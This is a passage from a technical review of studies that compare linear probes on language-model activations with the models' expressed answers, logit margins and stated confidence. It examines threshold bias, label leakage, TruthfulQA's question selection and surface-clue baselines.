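*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour yes and others strongly favour no. Its baseline is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no, so a model that always answers yes scores 0 per cent instead of 50.

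### Repairing the threshold

Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off for the margin on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one, again repeating this for each structure. The fitted cut-off was about 2.93 each time, and it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. No cut-off could raise it much further, because the remaining errors are conclusions that the margin ranks wrongly.

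The repair doesn't need labels, since answering YES for the half of the conclusions with the highest margins also gave 81.0 per cent. This method requires a batch of questions and the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid, so it wouldn't help someone with a single question.

A fitted cut-off also works well only for prompts like the one it was fitted on. When the researchers applied it to other phrasings, accuracy was 77 to 83 per cent where the offsets were similar and 63 to 75 per cent where they differed by two standard deviations. Accuracy was only 55.9 per cent when the bias was estimated from prompts with placeholder text instead of real content, a method other researchers have used for classification tasks.

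Comparing margins in pairs avoids the cut-off altogether. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) asks a model about a good and a bad sentence separately and counts the pair as correct if:

log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good)

Moving the terms for each sentence to the same side gives:

log P(Yes | good) − log P(No | good) > log P(Yes | bad) − log P(No | bad)

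Each side is now a logit margin, because the softmax divides both words' scores by the same sum, which cancels out. A constant bias towards Yes adds the same amount to both sides, so it doesn't affect the comparison. For a question with one correct and one incorrect candidate, the rule is therefore K. Villuri and colleagues' valid and invalid conclusions also come in pairs, but their AUC of 0.887 pools all the arguments, so it may differ from K.

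### Worked examples as a change of threshold

Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as fitting the cut-off. The researchers measured the margins of the same 1,120 conclusions with and without the examples:

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Margin's AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Average margin, in standard deviations from 0 | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Margins above 0 | 100% | 52.2% |
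| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The AUC barely changed, so the examples mostly moved the margins to the right place relative to the decision threshold. They also reordered the margins somewhat (the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.79), but this improved the ranking only slightly. Someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude instead that the examples had taught the model to check a deduction.

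Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2 per cent. A better cut-off could have raised it only to 81 per cent, so the reasoning must have improved the verdicts themselves. The probe reached 89.8 per cent, so a user who lets the model reason gets about as many correct verdicts as a researcher who reads its activations when it answers without reasoning.

### What remains at 4 and 8 billion parameters

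The probe's lead over the margin shrinks in larger models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted cut-off | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| Margin's AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
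| 95% interval of the difference | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The interval for the 8-billion-parameter model starts at 0.0001, so it barely excludes zero. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling whole structures, because conclusions that share a structure tend to succeed or fail together. Models of these sizes also nearly solve the test. With a margin AUC of 0.979, no probe could score more than 0.021 higher.

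The small remainder still corresponds to real errors. Qwen3-4B answered 82 conclusions wrongly, and the probe got 52 of these (63.4 per cent) right. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0 per cent, so it also got about 30 conclusions wrong that the model had judged correctly. Using the probe's answers instead of the model's would therefore give about 22 more correct verdicts in 1,200.

The 8-billion-parameter model's free replies were less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model's, but not because of its threshold. The researchers counted 113 of its 1,200 replies as wrong because they contained neither YES nor NO. Of the other replies, 93.7 per cent were correct. Comparing the probe's AUC with the accuracy of free replies would show the gap growing from 0.057 at 4 billion parameters to 0.141 at 8 billion, although the probe's lead over the margin fell slightly.

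### Reversed margins and the maze

A shifted threshold can't explain every failure. In the 30 combinations with arbitrary labels, the prompt told the model to answer "B" if the premises support the conclusion and "A" if they don't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. Correcting the threshold left accuracy at about 50 per cent, because no threshold can correct a reversed ranking.

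Reversing the sign of the margin would turn an AUC of 0.03 into 0.97, so the output distinguishes the two verdicts almost perfectly but with the letters swapped. This doesn't fit any of the three causes, because the margin's AUC is neither high nor near 0.5, and the repair requires no access to activations. It does require labelled examples to show that the sign is wrong.

The maze task, in which the model judges where an ant on a grid ends up, tests whether the method correctly detects a lack of knowledge. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every claim, as it had in the logic task. On the long walks, of four to six steps, neither the margin nor the probe did much better than chance, even though the probe had 1,600 trials to work with, so a fitted threshold could not have made the answers good.

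On the short walks (two or three steps), the probe's AUC was 0.118 higher than the margin's, compared with a gap of 0.076 in the logic task, and the margin was less than half as far above chance as the probe. This weakens the general claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output. The results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters were closer to the pattern in the logic task. Its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted cut-off raised its accuracy from 52.5 to 70.9 per cent.

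### Beyond synthetic tasks and small models

Both tasks are synthetic and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues state these limits and add that they never changed the threshold inside a running model, so their evidence that the threshold causes the failure is indirect. When they had models write conclusions instead of judging them, a simple classifier that used only visible features of the text did at least as well as the probe.

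Results on more natural tasks differ. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared scores for programs that Qwen2.5-Coder had written. A probe separated working programs from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.677, while the probability the model assigned to its own program had an AUC of 0.703. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, where the probe reached 0.894 and the token probabilities of the whole response reached 0.752. The interval for this difference is 0.090 to 0.197, a much larger gap than the near-tie for a model of the same size in the logic task.

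The probability of a response is a weaker baseline than a logit margin because it also depends on how unusual the wording is. A closer equivalent of Villuri and colleagues' test would be to ask the model whether its finished solution is correct and measure the logit margin of its answer.

### Stated confidence as the expressed score

Other studies use the model's stated confidence, a number or word it writes to show how sure it is, instead of its answers or logits. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding two numbers that should have been multiplied. A linear probe detected these errors with an AUC above 0.98 in every model. The models' stated confidence was almost always at one end of the scale or the other,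 and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models know about the error but do not express it.

The probe detects whether the context contains an error, while the confidence rating concerns the model's own answer. When Goel and colleagues scored the same probe on whether the planted error had made the final answer wrong, its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. They had trained it to detect planted errors, so a probe trained to predict wrong answers might do better. An expressed score that matches the probe would be the logit margin for a direct question, such as whether an earlier step contains a mistake. They instead measured the uncertainty of the model's output tokens, which detected planted errors with an AUC of at most 0.694.

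Stated confidence is also a weak measure of the information in a model's output about whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same multiple-choice questions in four models. The probability of the chosen option separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later submit or withdraw its answer.

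A probe that beats only stated confidence may therefore have found no information that the logits lack. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports that probes on five open models had an AUC 0.07 to 0.15 higher, depending on the subject, than the confidence the models stated after answering. Token probabilities had about the same advantage in Kumaran's study, though the models and questions were different.

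The way a model is asked for its confidence also affects the answer. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule that penalised mistakes. Rank correlations between the three kinds of response were low, from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but they passed on about a quarter of those same questions when passing was an option.

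Sarfati and colleagues show that the gap can also depend on which property of the confidence scores a study measures. Their main model, an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, states a probability for each prediction about future events. These probabilities separated correct from incorrect predictions as well as the probe did (AUC 0.758 against 0.756). The probe was better only on calibration error, 0.044 against 0.093, because the model overstated its chances. Predictions it gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70 per cent of the time. Converting each stated probability into the observed success rate could correct this without access to the activations, just as a fitted cut-off corrects a model that always answers YES.

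In two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked the predictions better, by about 0.09 to 0.10 AUC. Sarfati and colleagues then removed the cases in which the reasoning the probe read already contained the answer or a probability. After that, the probe's lead was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that includes zero (−0.006 to 0.111), and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (0.069 to 0.149).

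## Trained probes against untrained answers

A probe usually needs hundreds or thousands of answers labelled correct or incorrect. Fitting a cut-off to a model's output scores means setting one number, which takes a few labelled examples. Most studies compare the probe with a model that is given no examples. The probe may then score higher partly because it has learned what kind of answer counts as correct in that test.

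### GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Liu and colleagues pointed out this imbalance in 2023. They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions from web searches, SciQ contains science exam questions, and CREAK contains true and false statements about particular people, places and things. For SciQ, they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer, so that all three tasks had two possible answers.

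For the expressed score, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on each dataset's training questions. The probe read the final layer's last hidden state after the model had processed a question and an answer. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Model | Model's answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
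| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The large gaps are all on CREAK. On BoolQ, the answer to about 62 per cent of the questions is yes, so always answering yes would score about as well as any of these methods. On CREAK, both models' answers were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues tried several prompt formats and saw no striking changes, but they used only one for the results and thought that better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK. A badly placed cut-off, like that of the model that always answered YES, could also explain scores near 50 per cent.

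Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, meaning that the probes' confidence matched their success rate more closely. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated, while its output probabilities were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. Training explains part of this difference, because logistic regression adjusts a probe's probabilities to match how often each label occurs, and the model's output probabilities had no such adjustment.

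Liu and colleagues then averaged the two scores, using 500 validation examples to choose the weights. The combination beat the probe in four of the six cases, so the model's answers contained information that the probe had missed. The paper describes the combination's gain over the probe on SciQ as nearly as large as the probe's gain over the model, but for GPT-J the two gains were 1.9 and 4.5 points. On BoolQ and SciQ, questions that only the model got right were nearly as common as those that only the probe got right. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

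The most important control was to fine-tune the model, since the probe had also been trained. The fine-tuned GPT2-XL reached about 85.7 per cent accuracy on SciQ, 67.5 on CREAK and 61.2 on BoolQ, beating the probe on two of the three datasets. On CREAK, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy by about 16 points, from chance to above the probe.

### What the output side may learn

In this control, the probe and the fine-tuned model both learned from labelled examples, but the probe had about 1,600 weights, while fine-tuning could change 1.5 billion. A fine-tuned model can store new facts, so its higher score on CREAK may partly reflect facts that the original GPT2-XL lacked. Using the model without fine-tuning avoids this risk but favours the probe.

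| Remedy | What the output side learns | Can it add tested facts? | What remains unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted cut-off | One number, or one constant per answer option | No | The probe can also change the ranking |
| Worked examples in the prompt | The format, and roughly how common each answer is | Only those in the examples | The probe usually gets many more labels |
| Fine-tuning | The format, answer frequencies and other patterns in the data | Yes, if they are in the training data | The score describes a changed model |
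| Test facts kept out of all training | Nothing by itself | No | Both sides can still learn patterns that training and test questions share |

The first two remedies required few resources and worked about equally well in the logic task of Villuri and colleagues. Neither can teach a model the tested facts if the examples leave them out. Fine-tuning is better for testing whether more training lets a model express information already in its weights. If a fine-tuned model matches the probe on facts absent from its fine-tuning data, the original model probably contained those facts but did not express them.

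Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of training for their probe, and Yang and colleagues did the same for whole models. This removes most of the danger in fine-tuning, but a probe or a fine-tuned model can still learn a rule that works only on one dataset, such as choosing the less popular answer.

A study can also give the probe fewer labels. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, did this for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. Their simplest classifier averages the hidden activations of correct answers and of incorrect answers, and scores a new answer by which average, or centroid, is nearer. First it uses the labels to reduce the activations to a few dimensions. Its AUC depended strongly on the number of labelled answers:

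| Labelled answers | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the centroid classifier | 0.638 | 0.780 | 0.827 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.907 |

In the study's main comparison, P(True) reached 0.64 for this model without any labels. The gap between the classifier and P(True) is therefore zero with ten labels and 0.27 with 400. The ten-label result overstates the classifier's performance, because the researchers had already used more labels to find the best layer.

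### Same questions, same options

However, more labels do not always create a gap. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* compares probes with the model's answers on the same questions and options, scoring both by accuracy. The model completes a phrase such as "The correct answer is (" and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of that phrase. Each question appears with its options in several orders, so neither the probe nor the model gains from favouring a position.

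The benchmarks cover exam questions (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge), biomedical research (PubMedQA), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and social bias (BBQ). The gaps below are the probe's accuracy minus the model's, in points:

| Benchmark | Options | Qwen2.5 7B | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and technology | 4 | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
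| MMLU, social sciences | 4 | 78.8 | +0.2 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 4 | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ, religion | 3 | 79.6 | +0.7 | 67.6 | +10.6 |
| BBQ, age | 3 | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |

The probe for MMLU's science questions had 10,040 training examples and gained 0.2 points over the model's own answers. The TruthfulQA probe had 2,208 and gained about 20. Both counts include repeats of the same questions in different orders, but the comparison still shows that training labels alone don't produce a large gap. The probe must also learn something that the model's answers lack, and on ordinary exam questions there was almost nothing to learn.

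The probe's accuracy is not an upper limit on what these models can express. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B chose the right option 47.8 per cent of the time and its probe identified it 50.3 per cent of the time, but the model got 91.6 per cent right when it wrote its own solutions. The larger Qwen3 14B chose the right option 63.5 per cent of the time, 6.9 points more than its probe.

For the output side, the researchers tried 32 prompt formats on validation data and kept the one that made the model spread its choices most evenly over the options. This reduces position bias but doesn't select for accuracy. They used validation accuracy to choose the probe's layer and when to stop training it. Choosing the prompt the same way would have treated the two sides more equally.

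### When "undetermined" is right half the time

BBQ has the largest gap, which depends heavily on the option "undetermined". This option is correct for about half the questions, because many of them describe two people without saying which one did something, but Llama 3.1 8B chose it far too rarely.

Suppose that Llama chose "undetermined" least often, in 13 per cent of cases, on the questions about age, where its accuracy was lowest. It would then have missed that answer on at least 37 of every 100 questions, and it made only 40 errors per 100. Nearly all its errors on this test would therefore come from naming a person when the text didn't settle the matter, and choosing "undetermined" more accurately could account for the whole gap of 29.3 points.

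The researchers suggest that the model contains the right answer when it is "undetermined" but tends to give a definite one anyway. Another possible explanation is that the probe was trained on labels in which "undetermined" was often correct, while the model's prompt didn't include this information. A probe can learn how often "undetermined" is correct even though the option changes position, as long as the hidden state encodes the option's position.

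Adding a fitted constant to the model's score for "undetermined", or giving it a prompt with a few worked examples in which the text leaves the answer open, would help to separate these explanations. If either closed the gap, the model could already tell the two kinds of question apart in its output scores. If neither did, there would be a much stronger case that the model has knowledge it does not use.

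### Ordinary facts and misconceptions

Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern with AUC. They compared P(True) with the centroid classifier on Qwen2-7B, using the same prompt for 500 items from each of four datasets. SciQ and CommonsenseQA test general knowledge, and FEVER tests whether claims are true.

| | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
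| Centroid classifier | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |
| Gap | +0.452 | +0.015 | +0.032 | −0.011 |

A faulty P(True) prompt is unlikely to explain the low score on TruthfulQA, because the scores on the other three datasets are high. Cho and colleagues argue that the model confidently repeats common misconceptions, so a score based on its output measures how strongly it favours the error. They conclude that internal scores have no general advantage and that the large gap is specific to this kind of question.

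The size of that gap is less certain than the pattern. P(True) for the same model on TruthfulQA is 0.64 in the study's main comparison and 0.477 in its comparison of four datasets, and this difference is larger than any gap on the ordinary questions. The study also describes P(True) as anti-correlated with correctness on TruthfulQA, but 0.477 on 500 items is hard to distinguish from chance. Reversing P(True) would raise the result only to 0.523, so the classifier must have learned more than to pick the answers the model rejects.

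Some evidence suggests that the model does contain information about these misconceptions. Cho and colleagues learned a direction from correct and incorrect answers, then added it to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while the model answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. Adding the direction lowered the error rate from 56 to 52 per cent, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61 per cent. Random directions changed the rate by less than a percentage point. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the researchers marked the answers by matching keywords, a method that agreed poorly with a language-model judge in a separate check.

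*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* describes a method that aligns the model's choice with the probe's. Although the method was fitted only on multiple-choice questions, it also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B's freely written answers to TruthfulQA from 41.7 to 44.2 per cent. The gain is small, but a probe that had learned only the style of the listed options should not have produced any.

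Other evidence suggests that much of the probe's success is specific to the dataset. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. Across eight models, the average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, so most of these probes were not much better than guessing. A probe that had learned a general signal of truth should have done better on these easier questions. Probes trained on several datasets and tested on one left out of training did much better. For Qwen2-7B, their average AUC on the same three datasets was 0.905.

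P(True) averages 0.936 on those same three datasets, so the untrained expressed score is slightly ahead when the probe has no labels from the test dataset. The most informative version of this experiment would train a probe on the ordinary datasets and test it on TruthfulQA, because a high score there could not come from patterns specific to the misconception questions.

All these probes learned from answers the researchers supplied. On CommonsenseQA, the centroid classifier had an AUC of 0.957 for supplied answers but only 0.688 for answers Qwen2-7B chose itself. A gap measured on supplied answers may therefore be much larger than the gap on the answers a user would see.

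### How the authors of TruthfulQA chose the questions

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and finance, according to TensorFlow's dataset description, *truthful_qa*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *TruthfulQA*, tested candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they learned from this to write the other 380, which they did not filter.

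The filter lowers GPT-3's expressed score by construction, and it can create a gap between expressed and probe scores where none existed. Suppose a model's answers and a probe are each right on 700 of 1,000 candidate questions, and both are right on the same 600. Each is then right alone on 100, and both are wrong on 200. Dropping every question the model answers correctly leaves 300, on which the model scores 0 per cent and the probe scores 33 per cent, although they were equally accurate before the selection.

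The real effect on later models must be weaker. The filter used GPT-3 and covered about half the questions, so it lowers a newer model's score only where that model makes the same errors. Many errors are probably shared, because most models learn from similar web text. But even without shared errors, the probe has an advantage, because it trains on questions selected the same way as the test questions and can learn what their correct answers have in common.

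Larger models seem to have outgrown some of these misconceptions. At the release of TruthfulQA, large models such as GPT-3 did worse than smaller ones, because they were better at reproducing the errors in their training text. By 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human baseline, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's authors. The gap between probe and answers has also narrowed with size in the Qwen3 family:

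| Model | Model's answers | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 78.7 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 85.8 | +14.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.5 | 89.1 | +9.6 |

The probe's accuracy rose by about 10 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the model's own accuracy rose by 23. The researchers interpret this as a sign that small models contain knowledge they can't turn into answers. The same result could also arise if the probe gets much of its score from patterns in the answers, which even a small model can represent.

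TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could use such patterns to reach 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. That is about as high as the probes' 76.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 80.1 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, though the number of options per question differs. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* presented a version with two options per question and wrong answers of similar length and format where possible, and reported that nearly all models scored higher on it. Guessing also scores higher with two options.

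Even paired answers contain some clues to which one is true. *Judging by the cover* found that 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", against 6 per cent of the false ones. This clue alone would give an AUC of about 0.595, far below the probes' 0.93. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as an explanation because a probe given only the length reached 0.54, but a probe can combine many weak clues.

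### Choosing the best layer

A researcher who trains one probe per layer and reports only the highest accuracy is selecting partly for luck. Suppose the probes for 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent. On 500 test answers, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the probes' errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 3.7 points too high on average. With 5,000 answers, it would be about 1.2 points too high. Probes for neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the real excess is smaller.

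This kind of selection can't explain a 20-point gap on TruthfulQA, but it could produce a gap as large as the one that remains on ordinary questions. Choosing the layer on separate validation data, as in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, or fixing it in advance avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues used the final layer throughout and saw no substantial difference with other layers.

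Cho and colleagues chose both the layer and the number of dimensions by average AUC on the same held-out data that gave the reported scores. They checked for bias by repeating the analysis for two models with a separate inner round of selection. Compared with the standard method, the AUC changed by only 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and rose for GPT-2 Large. But the inner round searched only over numbers of dimensions, and the standard method in this check always used eight. The check therefore provides little evidence about bias from choosing the layer, which matters far more. In the model they examined most closely, the AUC ranged from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best.

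The number of dimensions also affects the close results on the ordinary datasets, because the classifier's scores there use whichever number did best on each dataset. With eight dimensions throughout, the classifier would tie with P(True) on SciQ at 0.952, lead by 0.023 on FEVER with 0.954, and trail by 0.054 on CommonsenseQA with 0.871.

### A probe that never saw a correct answer

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues argue that probes for correctness mostly detect how strongly the model favours an answer. To measure this preference, they showed each of four base models the options of a multiple-choice question under every assignment of letters, and averaged the model's scores for each option. They then trained a linear probe without correctness labels. For each of 100 questions, they took one wrong answer that the model favoured and one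 that it did not, and trained the probe to score the favoured one higher.

They tested it on 1,165 questions from ARC-Challenge, each with four options. The expressed score was the mean log-probability of an answer's tokens, which gives the same ranking as length-normalised answer probability. Both methods scored the same options, and each method's highest-scoring option counted as its choice. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

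| Model | Mean log-probability | Probe trained on wrong answers only | Probe trained on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 86.6 |

The probes in the last column also learned from the model's preferences, but from any pair of answers with a large difference in preference. They beat the expressed score by 14 to 28 points without ever seeing an answer marked as correct, so knowledge of the dataset's correct answers can't explain the gap.

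Hidden knowledge doesn't easily explain the gap either, because the probe was trained on the model's own output. It learned to reproduce the model's preferences when all the options are shown together, and these predict the right answer better than the probability of each answer on its own. The gap is therefore largely between two expressed scores. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B chose the right option on ARC-Challenge 90.9 per cent of the time, and the probe there added nothing. The probe that beat mean log-probability by 29 points was tested on nearly the same model and dataset, though the version of the model differed and the *Bridging* test had three options.

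The choice of training examples can also reverse the result. When Yu and colleagues trained on pairs that the model favoured almost equally, the probes for the two Gemma models scored 42.8 and 48.4 per cent, well below mean log-probability. In another experiment, which did use correctness labels, probes trained on questions where the model favoured the correct answer beat mean log-probability in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while probes trained on questions where the model favoured a wrong answer scored below mean log-probability in all twelve.

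Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe in the first of these ways, so it may have learned partly to detect what the model favours. The probability of producing an answer can't fully explain the probe's rankings, because the probe sometimes ranked first a correct name that the model never produced. They could train a second probe on pairs of wrong answers and compare the two on the same candidates to find out how much of the lead over P(True) depends on this training.

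## What a probe must beat: surface clues and other models

A probe can score above chance by using any feature of the activations that correlates with correct answers, even if that feature isn't knowledge. For example, longer answers may be right more often than short ones, and questions about famous people may be easier than questions about obscure ones. Hidden states encode text length and question topic, so a probe can use either to predict correctness.

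### Baselines above chance

To find out how much of a probe's score comes from surface clues, researchers train a second classifier that lacks either the true labels or the tested model's activations.

| Baseline | What the rival classifier gets | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The same activations, with "correct" and "incorrect" reassigned at random | Chance patterns and faults in the test |
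| Visible features | Length, format and similar properties of the text | Errors that show on the surface |
| Question difficulty | Facts about the question, such as its topic or number of steps | Which questions are easy |
| Separate text encoder | Numbers from a small network that represents the meaning of a text | Clues in the wording and topic |
| Another model's activations | Hidden states of a comparable language model reading the same question | Whatever a similar model could work out |

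A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance, because the labels no longer contain anything to learn, but such probes often score higher. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin trained probes to pick the best answer from a group, where guessing succeeds 28 per cent of the time. Four probes trained on shuffled labels scored 33 to 42 per cent, and Kirin did not find out why. One probe trained on the real labels, at an early layer, scored 40 per cent, which is 12 points above guessing but only about 6 above the same probe trained on shuffled labels.

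Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe relies on clues in the text, because it also breaks the link between those clues and the labels. In Villuri and colleagues' yes/no experiment, the probe easily passed a shuffled-label test. But a classifier that measured only how many words a conclusion shared with its premises had an AUC of 0.759, and one using a separate text encoder reached 0.642. The probe's AUC was 0.964, so in that experiment the text explains only part of its score.

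### Ten visible features of written answers

Villuri and colleagues designed the yes/no experiment after a more common design had failed. They had models write their own conclusions to the logic problems and trained probes on the writing model's activations to predict which conclusions were correct. As a rival, they trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answer, which described its length, format and completeness. They tested both on problems outside the training set:

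| How the researchers labelled the answers | Ten visible features (AUC) | Probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language-model judges, strict, 4B model | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Language-model judges, lenient, 4B model | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the two kinds of information did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so the errors were visible without any knowledge of logic.

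The keyword labels caused a separate problem. A keyword rule marks an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference. If the reference is "the application builds and the module passes its tests", the rule would accept "the application does not build, although the module passes its tests" because nearly all the words match, and it might reject a correct paraphrase. Two language models that judged the answers independently agreed on 99 to 100 per cent of them. By their strict standard, the share of correct answers fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent, so at least 65 per cent of the answers the keyword rule had accepted were wrong.

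Labels produced by a keyword rule create an apparent internal signal because they depend on the form of the answer. A long answer is more likely to contain the keywords, and the hidden state encodes both length and vocabulary, so a probe can predict the label well without any information about whether the conclusion follows. Testing the probe on new problems doesn't reveal this, because the same rule produces the labels there too.

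Villuri and colleagues also tried probes that read the activations before the model started writing, so the form of the answer couldn't help the probes. Four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat all of these probes. The researchers conclude only that this design can't show that the activations contain knowledge.

### Clues in the question

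Difficulty can be easy to predict from a question's text. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer questions correctly, using a text encoder about 350 times smaller than Llama. Their classifier did not use Llama's activations, yet its AUC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

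A probe can use surface clues in the question to predict whether an answer will be marked correct. Questions with two options are easier to guess, and a model may be strong in science and weak in history. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to this type of question tend to be labeled "incorrect".

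On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Seo and colleagues then separated the domains, so that no domain in the test had appeared in training. They compared a probe (here a three-layer network) with the text encoder and with two confidence scores computed from the probabilities of the model's first answer token. The last column gives the better of the two confidence scores:

| Domains in training and test | Probe | Text encoder | Best confidence score |
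|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.710 |
| Separate | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.731 |

The internal score beat the expressed one by 0.178 when the training and test domains overlapped, but trailed it by 0.028 when they were separate. A simpler probe might have dropped less, because a three-layer network can easily overfit its training domains, while the confidence scores have only a couple of adjustable parameters.

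The probe's lead over the text encoder grew from 0.062 to 0.128. Seo and colleagues attribute this lead to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Subtracting one score from the other assumes that surface clues and self-awareness contribute additively to AUC, which isn't guaranteed. The probe also has less room to improve on an encoder that already reaches 0.826.

A dataset can make one surface clue nearly identical to the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes benchmarks that combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets the first kind right and the second kind wrong, so a probe can predict correctness by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper adds obscure questions from before the cut-off, which models often get wrong. It also requires a probe to beat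 a classifier based on features such as year, domain, length and keywords. According to the paper, probing studies usually omit this control.

### Probes on other models' activations

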